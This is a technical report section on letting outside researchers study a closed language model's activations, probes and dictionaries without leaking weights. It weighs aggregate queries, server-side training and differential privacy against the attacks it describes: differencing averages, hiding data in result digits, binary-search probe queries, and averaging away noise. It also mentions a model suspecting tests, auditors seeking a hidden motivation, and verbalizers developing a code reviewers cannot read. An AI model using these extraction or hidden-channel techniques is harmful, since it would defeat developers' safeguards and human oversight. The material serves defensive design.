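Suppose the server permits averages of one entry of an activation. A researcher asks for the average over 1,000 texts, A, and then for the average over the same texts plus one new text and minus none, which makes 1,001. Call this second average B. The total over 1,001 texts minus the total over 1,000 is the value for the new text:

value for the new text = 1,001 × B − 1,000 × A

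If a researcher requests the average of one activation entry over 1,000 texts and gets 0.4000, then adds one text and gets 0.4011, the added text's value is 1,001 × 0.4011 − 1,000 × 0.4000, or about 1.5. Both queries meet the minimum number of texts, but together they reveal a single text's value. Repeating this for all 10,000 entries gives that text's complete activation. If the server refuses to average single entries, the same subtraction still works on the average change in a logit and reveals the effect of an intervention on one prompt.

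Rounding obscures a single text's value far more than it distorts the average. With three decimal places, the researcher sees 0.400 and 0.401 and calculates 1.4 for the target text. Each average may be off by 0.0005, and multiplying by the number of texts makes the result uncertain by about 1 in either direction. In general, with n texts and a rounding step of r, the uncertainty is about n × r, while the average itself is off by at most r/2. But an attacker can repeat the calculation with different sets of 1,000 other texts and average the results. If the rounding errors behave like independent random errors, the typical error falls from about 0.4 to 0.04 after 100 repetitions, which require 200 answers.

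An attacker can also get around the minimum without subtraction. They could submit the same text 1,000 times, so the server would have to require different texts. That is not enough, because an activation in this kind of language model depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. If 1,000 texts all open with "The Colosseum is in the city of" and then continue differently, they share the same activations throughout the opening, and the average at each token there equals the activation itself. The server therefore has to count different openings. An attacker who is allowed to intervene can also copy one activation into 1,000 unrelated runs and ask for the average at that layer, so the server must not report activations at a place that the researcher has overwritten.

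One remedy for differencing is to divide the texts in advance into fixed groups of 1,000 and answer questions only about whole groups, so that no two groups differ by a single text. However, researchers then cannot remove a faulty text or study a subset that interests them later. Alternatively, the server could compare each query with all earlier ones and refuse sets that overlap too much, but this would also block honest researchers, who routinely rerun an analysis after adding or dropping a few examples. The comparison would also have to include other people's queries, since two accounts could each request one of the two averages.

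### One number with a hidden message

Researchers who develop new methods need functions that are not on any preapproved list. If a developer lets them write their own, requiring each function to take 1,000 texts and return a single number does not ensure that the number summarizes those texts. A function could use only one of the texts, or use none and return the model's hidden width.

A malicious function can also hide data in an ordinary-looking result. Python normally stores a number with 15 or 16 significant digits. The function could put the probe's real accuracy, 0.87, in the first two digits and hidden data in the next 13. Those 13 digits hold about 43 bits, enough for two entries of an activation. Rounding the result to three decimal places leaves only one spare digit. The counting bound still applies, so an attacker could not get a terabyte of weights out this way in any realistic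 time. But the function runs where the weights are, so it can use the server's computing power to choose the most valuable bits to send.

An intervention graph makes such functions easier to control than arbitrary code does. In the original design, the graph lists every operation, so the developer could check before the run that each saved value comes from a permitted one. The list of permitted operations would have to be much shorter than NNsight's, which covers all 217 basic operations of PyTorch, the software library NNsight builds on, because researchers can combine those into almost any function. The newer design runs ordinary Python directly, so the developer would have no complete list of operations to check.

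*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a looser restriction. An AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra, looked for flaws that the researchers had planted in medical prediction models. It could send code that ran beside a model, but could not access the weights, files or network. The tool blocked imports and certain names, cut most of the detail from error messages, and limited each call to 60 seconds and 20,000 characters of output. The researchers call the tool "a guard and not a security boundary". It was adequate for keeping the auditor from seeing where the flaws were, but it would be a weak defence against model theft, because the output of a single call, in ordinary keyboard characters, can carry about 130,000 bits, most of a 160,000-bit activation.

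A fixed list of functions blocks the most direct attacks, and the developer could have someone review any proposed addition. But researchers still choose the inputs to those functions. Suppose the server reports the accuracy of any probe that a researcher submits. An attacker submits a probe that looks only at entry 17 and predicts "yes" if that entry is above 0.5, along with 1,000 texts that share an opening and are all labeled "yes". Every text has the same activation at the chosen token, so the accuracy is either 0 or 1, which reveals whether entry 17 is above 0.5. Sixteen such queries, each halving the remaining range, determine the entry to 16 bits. The attack fails if the texts must come from fixed groups with different openings, because the results then show only how entry 17 varies across a group. Without that restriction, recovering a complete activation takes 160,000 queries, or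 160 days at a thousand queries a day.

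## Can probes and sparse dictionaries be trained without exporting activations?

Under an aggregate-only rule, a probe has to be trained on the server before the server can report the probe's accuracy. This is possible because each training step uses an activation only to calculate a correction to the probe, and the server can then delete the activation.

### Training beside the model

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects lies and has a set of replies, labelled y = 1 for a lie and y = 0 for an honest reply. The probe consists of a vector w with d entries and a single number b. Given an activation h, it estimates the probability of a lie as

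p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The loss, which measures how wrong the probe is, equals −log p for a lie and −log(1 − p) for an honest reply, averaged over the texts. Training usually starts from w = 0 and b = 0 and lowers the loss in small steps:

new w = old w − η × average of (p − y)h

Here η is the step size, and b gets a similar correction. The researcher supplies the texts and labels, and the server trains the probe. The server then tests the probe on texts it held back from training and returns the loss and accuracy, which fit in four bytes.

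Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code for training a linear probe remotely on Llama-3.1-405B. The researcher sends the whole training loop as one request, so activations don't have to be transferred between steps. However, the code returns the probe's weights along with the loss. Another of their examples trains a small add-on for Llama-3.1-70B and returns the add-on's parameters to the researcher. A developer that wanted to keep the trained probe or add-on in-house would have to block the lines of code that return it.

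A sparse dictionary takes more computation, but its training has the same structure. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models. Each autoencoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, and then turns f back into an approximate activation ĥ:

f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

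The function σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The columns of W₂ are the dictionary's vectors, and λ sets how strongly training favours using only a few of them. The server again needs h only to calculate the loss and the corrections.

McDougall and colleagues evaluate a dictionary with three measures that would each fit an aggregate-only rule. These are the average number of active features, the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, and how much worse the model predicts text when ĥ replaces h. But they warn that researchers do not agree on any reliable measure of a dictionary's quality, so someone who receives good results on all three still does not know whether the features are meaningful.

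### How much data stays on the server

With d = 10,000, each activation takes up 20 KB, so training a dictionary on 5 × 10⁸ activations requires 10 TB of data, ten times the size of the terabyte model. Under the last section's bandwidth cap of 5 GB a day, the download would take five and a half years.

That number of activations is realistic. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) used 500 million tokens to train dictionaries for one layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model with a width of 4,096. At 16 bits per entry, those activations take up about 4 TB, while the model takes up about 16 GB. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used a billion tokens for a model of the same width, or about 8 TB. Small experiments need much less. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used five million activations, which for GPT-2 take up less than 8 GB.

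The largest projects produce far more data than anyone would want to download. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. These activations took up about 33 TB after compression. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes (110,000 TB) for all of Gemma Scope 2.

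By contrast, the training run in *Size Doesn't Matter* took 244,140 steps. If the server reported the loss once every thousand steps, the researcher would receive about 500 bytes.

The developer would have to supply the computing power, though. Goodfire modified an inference server, the software that runs a model for many users at once, and processed 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. At that rate, processing 500 million tokens would take about ten hours, not counting the time to train the dictionary.

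### What a trained probe gives away

A finished probe with d = 10,000 takes up 20 KB, the same as an activation, and reveals the hidden width just as easily. In the worst case, the probe is an activation. Suppose a researcher submits a single text with the label 1 and asks for one training step. Since w and b start at 0, p is ½, and the formula gives

w = ηh / 2

The researcher chose η, so doubling w and dividing by η recovers the complete activation.

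A minimum of 1,000 texts does not prevent this. The researcher can train two one-step probes on the same 1,000 texts, changing one label from 0 to 1 for the second probe. Their weights then differ by ηh / 1,000, where h is the activation for the relabelled text. More training steps make the calculation harder, but under this formula w is always a weighted sum of the activations from the training texts.

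What the probe predicts matters even more. The sample probe from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues predicts one layer's output from the previous layer's output, rather than a yes/no label, so it is a matrix that approximates a layer of the model. With d = 10,000, it would have 10⁸ entries and take up 200 MB. If a researcher used the same code on a linear step, with enough varied texts, the probe would converge on that step's actual weights. Developers should therefore let researchers predict only labels the researchers supply, not the model's internal values.

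The simplest precaution is to keep the probe on the server and give the researcher a name for it, such as "lie-probe-3". Little research depends on seeing the 10,000 entries of the probe's vector. The researcher can still test the probe on new texts or ask the server to add its vector to the model's activations. To check whether two probes point in similar directions, the researcher can request the cosine of the angle between them, a single number.

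### What a dictionary gives away

A dictionary with a million features for a layer of width 10,000 has two matrices of 10¹⁰ entries each. Together they take up 40 GB at 16 bits, or 4% of the terabyte model. Dictionaries for all 100 layers would take up 4 TB, four times as much as the model, so the counting bound would no longer rule out a full copy of the weights. Real dictionaries can also be larger than their model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release from the Qwen team, includes dictionaries with about 80,000 features each for all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. One such set takes up about 107 GB at 16 bits, roughly twice the size of the model.

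An honestly trained dictionary contains much less information about the weights than its size allows. It describes the directions that a layer's activations tend to combine and the angles between them, but nobody can run the model with it. *Qwen-Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2* cover models whose weights are already public, so they provide no evidence about how much a dictionary would help someone copy a closed model.

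Releasing a dictionary also makes later answers more revealing. In *Qwen-Scope*, each activation becomes a sum of at most 50 or 100 features. In a dictionary of a million features, identifying one takes about 20 bits and giving its strength takes perhaps another 16, so 100 features take up about 450 bytes. Anyone with the dictionary can use those bytes to rebuild an approximation of a 20 KB activation. A developer that had released the dictionary would therefore have to treat a list of active features and their strengths almost like the activation itself.

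A dishonest researcher could also hide data in a dictionary. Changing the last bit of each number would barely affect how well the dictionary works, yet the last bits of 2 × 10¹⁰ numbers can hold 2.5 GB, more than twice the size of the final matrix in the earlier example. If the developer's own code does the training, the researcher has no easy way to hide data in those bits.

### Four ways to share a dictionary

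| Arrangement | What the researcher can verify | What others can reproduce | What the researcher can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers query the dictionary on the server | How features respond to their own texts, and what happens when they change a feature | The same queries, while the service lasts | Results and feature numbers |
| The developer releases only labels and example texts | Whether the examples fit the labels | Nothing that requires the model | The labels and examples |
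| The developer releases the dictionary after review | The vectors and the angles between them | Any analysis of the vectors alone | The dictionary, if the licence allows it |
| Researchers develop a method on open models, and the developer's staff run it | The method on open models, and a few controls on the closed one | The work on open models | The method, and any results the developer clears |

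**Querying on the server** still allows most of the research. *Qwen-Scope* describes a common way to find a feature, which is to compare its average strength on texts with a given property to its average on texts without it. The server can do this for all one million features and return the index numbers of the top twenty, which take up about 50 bytes. The researcher can then ask the server to strengthen or suppress one of them. In one *Qwen-Scope* example, a model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, and suppressing a single Chinese-language feature removed the Chinese. A researcher could see that result in the text output without receiving any vector.

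This approach leaves researchers dependent on the host. Goodfire offered the dictionary in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* through an API, but had retired the API by February 2026. Researchers could continue on their own machines because Llama is an open model and Goodfire had made the dictionaries public in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. If the developer of a closed model retired such a service, nobody outside the company could repeat the published experiments.

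**Labels and examples** are much smaller. A million labels of 100 bytes each take up 100 MB. *Qwen-Scope* suggests having a language model, instead of a researcher, write each label after reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. McDougall and colleagues test a label by giving a model the label and a shuffled list of texts, and asking which ones activate the feature. A developer could publish the scores from this test, but outsiders would have to trust them. They could not look for texts that activate a feature but don't fit its label, or find out whether the feature affects the model's answers. The examples should come from public texts, because otherwise they could reveal training data.

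**Releasing the dictionary** is standard practice for open models, but for a closed model the disclosure would outweigh the benefit to outsiders. A dictionary takes activations as input, so without them an outsider could study its vectors but could not check which texts activate them. The release would also reveal the layer's hidden width and geometry. Reviewers could check the file's dimensions and remove certain features, but they could not read all 20 billion numbers in it.

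Releasing a dictionary does not make its training reproducible either. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Google and the Qwen team trained their dictionaries on proprietary text. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares several public releases, one of which was published without the number of tokens used in training. By contrast, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* released the training data for one of its two DeepSeek R1 dictionaries. A researcher training a dictionary on a closed model could choose a public collection of texts, so at least the training text would be open.

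**Letting the developer's staff run the method** exposes the least, since the researcher never accesses the closed model. The researcher can debug the method on an open model and publish the code. But a method usually needs changes to work on another model. McDougall and colleagues found that the typical size of an activation can vary by several orders of magnitude between parts of a model, and they rescale activations before training. The Qwen team left out activations of extreme size, which were most common in two of its seven models. The developer's staff would have to make similar choices, and the researcher would need a record of them to interpret the result.

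Staff could also make mistakes or choose the most flattering run. To catch mistakes, the researcher could include two control probes. One would have shuffled labels and should be right about half the time if the labels are balanced. The other would have an easy task, such as telling French from English. But staff who were determined to mislead the researcher could recognise the controls and run only those properly. This arrangement also shows the developer the researcher's test, which may be a reason to avoid it when the developer has a stake in the result.

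Apart from individual arrangements such as Goodfire's work at OpenAI, no developer appears to offer outsiders a dictionary or trained probe for a closed model. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists many for open models such as Llama, GPT-2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The technique also works on closed models. Tlaie and Farrell note that researchers have scaled sparse autoencoders up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models. For most studies, querying on the server looks like the best of the four arrangements, if the developer commits to keeping the dictionary available for some years.

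### Descriptions in words

Some newer tools describe an activation in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to accept activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models, which both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, turns z back into an activation. Training rewards texts that make the reconstruction accurate:

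loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

From the text alone, the reconstructor recovers 60% to 80% of the variance among activations (after scaling them all to the same length). According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), each description is hundreds of tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000, 300 tokens can hold at most about 5,000 bits, or 3% of the size of a 10,000-entry activation. The reconstructor supplies much of the missing information because it is a partial copy of the model and already encodes how the model represents text. Someone who has only the description cannot repeat the reconstruction, so the developer should keep the reconstructor on the server.

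The developer must also keep the verbalizer, because it is a modified copy of the whole model and releasing it would come close to releasing the weights. Anthropic used these tools on Claude Opus 4.6, but the trained versions it released are for open models, so outsiders can test the method but can't check its results on Claude.

Descriptions can also leak information other than weights. The training tasks in *Activation Oracles* include answering questions about a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's text. A researcher might use such a tool to read a system prompt that the developer wanted to hide. The loss above also doesn't require z to be readable. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues keep it readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries and then penalising it for drifting from normal language. A researcher who controlled the training could remove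 the penalty and let the two models develop a code that human reviewers could not read.

An aggregate-only rule would stop a server from releasing individual descriptions, but the server could still report how many of them mention a given topic. Anthropic reports results of this kind. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although Claude never said so. In real conversations, the figure was under 1%.

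Anthropic also tested whether automated auditors could discover a model's hidden motivation by reading the descriptions. Auditors with the description tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. Separately, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker, and researchers used this clue to find faulty training data.

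But the descriptions can be wrong. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Tools of this kind can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies cases where an activation contains a concept but the oracle's output leaves it out. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across descriptions and check them with other methods. An outsider who received only a percentage could not do this, so the developer might also release a random sample of the descriptions after reading them for secrets, which a person can do with a few hundred short texts but not with a matrix of numbers.

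## What does noise on activations and gradients protect?

Even a summary statistic can expose a single record, as in the example of two averages that differ by one text. A developer can make this harder by adding random noise to every result. Tlaie and Farrell recommend a form of noise called differential privacy, which they expect to hide both training examples and the model's structure. But the amount of noise needed depends on what the developer wants to protect, and the usual way of calculating that amount does not protect the model.

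### The definition and a worked example

Suppose a server reports the mean activation over 100,000 prompts, and someone wants to know whether a certain prompt about the Colosseum was among them. Let D be the set with that prompt and D′ the same set with a different prompt in its place. Two sets that differ in one record are neighbours. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and any set S of possible answers,

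Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no answer can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with the Colosseum prompt in the set as without it, apart from a small allowance δ. Someone who was 50% sure that the prompt was in the set could become at most about 62% sure after seeing the answer.

The noise has to be large enough to cover the sensitivity, Δ, which is the furthest the true answer can move when one record changes. The Gaussian mechanism adds independent, normally distributed noise to each entry of the answer, with standard deviation

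σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

This formula holds for ε below 1. Activations have no maximum length, so the server first clips them, which means that it shortens any activation longer than 1 to length 1. Replacing one clipped activation with another can move the answer by at most 2, from a vector to its opposite. If the server releases a single activation with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, then

σ = 2 × √(2 ln 125,000) / 0.5 ≈ 19.4

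With d = 10,000, the noise has a length of about σ√d, or 1,940, while the activation's length is at most 1, so the noisy activation is useless. In a mean over n prompts, however, each prompt has a weight of only 1/n, so Δ falls to 2/n.

| Prompts in the mean | Noise per entry | Total length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 1,940 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.00019 | 0.02 |

The mean over 100,000 prompts remains usable unless it is very short. Over 1,000 prompts, the noise is longer than the mean itself, but it is spread over 10,000 directions. A researcher who only needs the mean's component in one direction, such as a probe's, can still measure it with a typical error of 0.02.

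The server also has to choose a clipping limit. A limit that is too low distorts most activations, but raising it increases the noise in proportion. A few extremely large activations, like those the Qwen team left out of its dictionaries, make the choice harder.

The gradient for one activation has d entries, as the activation does, so it needs the same noise. The gradient for all the weights is much harder to release. If it has 10¹² entries, the same noise per entry produces a noise vector of length 194 even in a mean over 100,000 prompts, while the clipped gradient has length at most 1.

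### The guarantee covers a prompt

In this example, the noise protects a single prompt. A researcher who wrote the prompts already knows them, so the noise can't keep them secret from that researcher. The guarantee is more useful when the prompts belong to the developer or its customers, such as prompts from real conversations or a private test set.

The weights are the same in D and D′, so the guarantee does not cover them. For example, the gradient of the logit for "Rome" is the same row of the final matrix for every prompt, so the sensitivity of the mean gradient is zero. The server could publish all 10,000 weights in that row, with no noise, and still satisfy the definition. Even if the server clipped the gradients and added the noise for 100,000 prompts, the researcher would learn the direction of the row with an error of about 2%.

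Even with noise, prompts that share an opening also reveal a complete activation. With 100,000 such prompts, the mean is that activation plus noise with a total length of only 0.02. This leak is consistent with the guarantee, because changing any one prompt would hardly affect the mean. The server would therefore still need the separate rule about different openings.

Private training protects a different secret, the individual training record. At each step, the developer clips the gradient from each training example and adds noise to the average. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) proves a limit on how much a model trained this way can help anyone extract a training example. The limit holds even for an attacker who reads the weights directly, so it does not keep the weights secret. The proof covers an attacker who watches the training itself only if the guarantee extends to every step.

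*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) makes the same point with a contrived training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The method is differentially private because the resulting model reveals nothing about the training data, but an attacker can still recover the weights by solving a few equations.

Tlaie and Farrell's two aims, hiding the training data and hiding the model's structure, therefore need separate treatment. To hide a training example by adding noise to answers, a developer would need to bound how much training on that example could have changed the answers, which is difficult for a large network. Adding noise during training avoids that problem. As for the model's structure, an activation with 10,000 entries still has 10,000 after noise is added, so anyone who receives it can tell how wide the layer is.

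### What a guarantee for the weights would require

Protecting the weights would require D and D′ to be two models instead of two sets of prompts, and the answer to be almost as likely from one model as from the other. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* suggested such a guarantee for models with similar parameters, but left open how it would work and what privacy budget it would need.

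In the strictest version, any two models are neighbours. A probe might be right every time on one model and never on the other, so the sensitivity of its accuracy is 1. With the same ε and δ as before, σ is 9.7, and a true accuracy of 0.87 could easily be reported as −6 or 11. Adding more prompts does not reduce the noise, because the two models can differ on all of them. The mean activation would need noise with a total length of 1,940 for any number of prompts.

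This version also defeats the purpose of the research. A safety researcher wants to know whether a particular model has a dangerous property, but the guarantee requires a safe model and an unsafe one to give nearly the same answers.

A weaker version would treat two models as neighbours only if their weights were within some small distance of each other. *Inference Privacy* (2024) does this for users' inputs. It makes an input hard to tell apart from others within a chosen radius, and scales the noise to the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the model can magnify a change in its input. If moving the weights by the chosen distance could change a probe's accuracy by at most 0.001, the noise would be about one percentage point, which many researchers could accept.

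The protection would fade as models got further apart, though. For two models 20 such steps apart, the guarantee allows an effective ε of 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. An attacker might therefore learn the weights roughly, and a rough copy may be all the attacker wants. The developer would also have to prove the figure of 0.001. A proof has to allow for the worst case, and if each of 100 layers could at worst double a small difference, the proven bound on its growth would be a factor of 2^100. Real differences probably grow much less, but the developer has to set the noise according to the proven bound.

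*CREDIT* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to a model's embeddings (its vectors for inputs), which caps the mutual information between them and the embeddings of any other model. The owner can then set a threshold for deciding whether a suspicious model is a copy. This may help the owner prove a theft afterwards, but it does not prevent one.

### Asking the same question again

If the server adds fresh noise to each answer, a researcher can repeat the query k times and take the average. The true answer stays the same and the noise partly cancels out, which leaves

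noise in the average = σ / √k

The single activation in the worked example has noise of 19.4 per entry, while a typical entry of a vector with length 1 and 10,000 entries is about 0.01. The researcher would have to average about 3.8 million repeated answers to bring the noise down to that size. At 20 KB each, the answers would total 75 GB and take 15 days to download under the earlier cap of 5 GB a day. Smaller noise is much easier to remove. For example, if a probe's accuracy is reported with noise of one percentage point, the researcher can measure it to a tenth of a point with 100 repeats. Each repeat uses up some of the privacy budget, so the formal guarantee fails only if the server does not count repeats.

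In *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used repeated queries to copy logistic regression models that had a differentially private defence. A model with n inputs has n + 1 coefficients, so they chose n + 1 independent queries, repeated each one many times, and used the averaged answers to solve for the coefficients. Their copies matched the originals 61% to 67% of the time after 1,000 queries and 88% after 20,000. The team attributes this to the constant privacy budget, which gives every repeat the same kind of noise, and proposes sorting queries into random groups with unpredictable budgets.

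Another remedy is to give each query fixed noise, so that repeating the query returns the same number. This also lets honest researchers reproduce their results. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of noise against the attack that finds a model's hidden width from its logits. Independent noise stopped working once the attacker averaged about 40 repeats. Adding one fixed vector to the logits for all prompts also failed, because the differences between logit vectors stayed the same.

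To solve this, they feed the model's last activation and a secret key into a cryptographic function and generate the noise from the result. The same prompt then always gets the same noise, while different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. In one variant, the team sorted the noise into the same order as the logits to keep the most likely tokens on top, but the sorted noise alone was enough to reveal the width of Mistral-7B, an open model. The version they recommend first distorts the logits without changing their order, then adds Gaussian noise. It withstood every attack they tried.

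Fixed noise does less to protect weights. An attacker can estimate the weights of a linear step by querying n different prompts once each and fitting the results by least squares. Each answer has its own noise but depends on the same weights, so the error in the estimate still falls by a factor of about √n. To measure a single activation, an attacker can try something similar by making harmless changes to the prompt and averaging the results.

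*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) analyses this problem in general. It measures a defence by the attacker's expected error, and compares defences only at equal utility loss, which is the average gap between the true and the noisy answers. Otherwise, a server that returned pure noise would score best. The paper finds that independent noise barely protects a model. A stronger defence correlates the noise across answers, so that it cancels out more slowly. For a function of two inputs whose slope is bounded, the attacker's squared error after n queries falls in proportion to n^(−1/2) with independent noise, but might fall only as n^(−0.1) with strongly correlated noise. After a million queries, the squared error would be 1,000 times smaller in the first case and only about four times smaller in the second.

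Honest researchers also rely on averages, so noise that does not cancel out over an attacker's million prompts will not cancel out in a researcher's mean activation either. Wang and colleagues get their best results from noise designed against a particular attack. Such noise might leave some honest uses unaffected, but the server's operator would have to know which attack to expect.

Padding may be a simpler defence than noise if only the hidden width needs protecting. When Carlini and colleagues padded the final matrix of GPT-2 Small from a width of 768 to 1,024, their attack gave the wrong width. Storing Llama-7B's weights at 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which introduces small errors throughout the model, made no difference to the attack.

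### Experiments on noisy activations and gradients

*Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment for interpretability research. A steering vector is an average difference between a model's activations for desirable and undesirable answers, and adding it to the activations pushes the model towards the desirable ones. To protect each demonstration, meaning a prompt with its good and bad answers, the team clipped each difference, averaged the clipped differences and added Gaussian noise of 0.02 per entry. They steered five layers of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The total ε was 2.0 for the datasets with 1,000 demonstrations and 6.6 for the smallest, which had 290.

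The noise lowered scores on multiple-choice tests only slightly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-2 7B scored between 0.3 and 1.2 points lower with noisy steering than with ordinary steering. The results for longer answers are less reassuring. For sycophancy, hallucination and refusal, ordinary steering raised the score by only 0.12 out of 10, and noisy steering by 0.02. The difference is small partly because ordinary steering had so little effect.

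Goel and colleagues also tested the protection by planting invented place names in the demonstrations and trying to detect them from the steered model's output. On Llama-2, the detector missed 2% of the planted names without noise and 19% with it. The noise helped, but ε = 2 is a weak guarantee, which allows someone who starts at even odds to become 88% sure.

Most experiments with noisy activations concern split inference, where the user's device runs the first few layers of a model and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. The user wants to hide a prompt from the server, whereas the developer of a closed model wants to hide the model from the user. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, let the device run five layers and then tried to recover the prompt. Their attack starts with random input vectors and adjusts them until the first five layers produce the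 observed activations. It then replaces each vector with the nearest token.

Without noise, the attack recovered more than 98% of the tokens in most cases. On Qwen3-0.6B, at a noise level of 0.1, 95% of the tokens it recovered from general questions were still correct. At a level of 1, only 4% were correct, but the model's answers also broke down. For example, when a user asked why some people enjoy being scared by horror films, the model discussed whether an investment would be profitable. Fan and Wang don't give an ε for these noise levels. Their attack requires the weights of the first five layers, so a researcher who received activations from a closed model could not use it directly.

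*SpliTEE* (2026) reports an ε and much less damage to the model's output. It divides the work between a trusted execution environment and an ordinary GPU, and adds noise to the activations before sending them to the GPU. At ε = 0.5, 33% of the output tokens differed from the original model's. At ε = 10 and ε = 15, none did. The scheme can add so much noise because it corrects for it afterwards, and most of the remaining differences come from rounding errors in that correction. The noise protects the user's prompt from whoever runs the GPU. A developer can't use the same method to protect activations from a researcher, because a researcher who could remove the noise would have the exact activations.

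Different methods also define ε for different things, so their ε values are hard to compare. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) avoids this problem by adjusting each method until the same attack succeeds equally often, then comparing text quality.

Noise on gradients is used mainly for private training. Goel and colleagues note that this noise grows with the size of the model, which makes it hard to keep a model with billions of parameters accurate. As with the mean activation, the harm to accuracy is smaller than the total length of the noise suggests, because little of the noise falls in any one direction that matters. None of these experiments measured how well noise protects a large language model's weights from someone who receives its activations or gradients.

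### The Christchurch Call audit

Differential privacy has worked in a real audit of AI systems, although not an audit of their internals. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, four outside researchers studied the recommendation algorithms of LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion in 2023. They used PySyft, software that runs an outside researcher's code on a company's server. The nonprofit OpenMined worked on PySyft with the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and companies against extremist content online. New Zealand and France founded the alliance after a terrorist streamed the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack on Facebook.

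LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows. OpenDP explains that each row was the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. OpenDP's software added the noise, and LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget for each query. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a count of rows needs noise of about 10, which is negligible among 70 million. But someone who opens LinkedIn every day appears in many rows, so a guarantee covering one row would protect that person less than one covering all of a user's data.

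The noise protected the platforms' users while leaving visible the patterns the audit was meant to find. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology, finance and law were two to three times as prominent on LinkedIn as in US employment. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of videos on Dailymotion received 75% of the recommendations.

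The companies' own secrets depended on other safeguards. The data stayed on their servers, and Dailymotion reviewed the researchers' question and code before letting the code run (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). *Privacy-preserving third-party audits* concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. The audit supports this for users' privacy, but it is weak evidence about model theft because the researchers studied records of what the algorithms had recommended, not activations or gradients.

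For the audit, LinkedIn gave the researchers mock data for writing their code, but it was smaller and tidier than the real data, which had long tails and many outliers. Wagh and colleagues say the researchers had to learn about the real data through repeated requests. Someone who chose a clipping limit for activations by looking at an open model could run into the same problem.

### Which results tolerate noise

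The next table shows how much noise various results would need to protect a single prompt or prompt pair, again with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Each row assumes that the server releases only that result.

| Result | Noise with 1,000 prompts | Noise with 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe | 1 percentage point | 0.01 percentage points |
| Average change in a logit, clipped to ±10 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
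| The same for all 320 places in a sweep | 3.5 each | 0.035 each |
| Number of prompts that activate a feature | 10 | 10 |

Probe accuracy can still be measured well with noise. If a probe is right 87% of the time on 1,000 texts, the choice of texts makes that figure uncertain by about one percentage point. The noise adds about as much uncertainty, but its effect shrinks faster as the number of texts grows.

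A sweep of interventions needs more prompts. One prompt pair can affect all 320 numbers at once, so the sensitivity is √320 (about 18) times higher than for a single number. The noise would hide an average effect of 2 with 1,000 pairs, but the same effect would be obvious with 100,000.

Training a probe on noisy gradients is feasible because the probe is small. If each step uses 100,000 texts, the noise in one step has a total length of about 0.02, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. For a dictionary with 2 × 10¹⁰ entries, the noise has a total length of 27. Training either one takes many steps, and each step uses some of the privacy budget.

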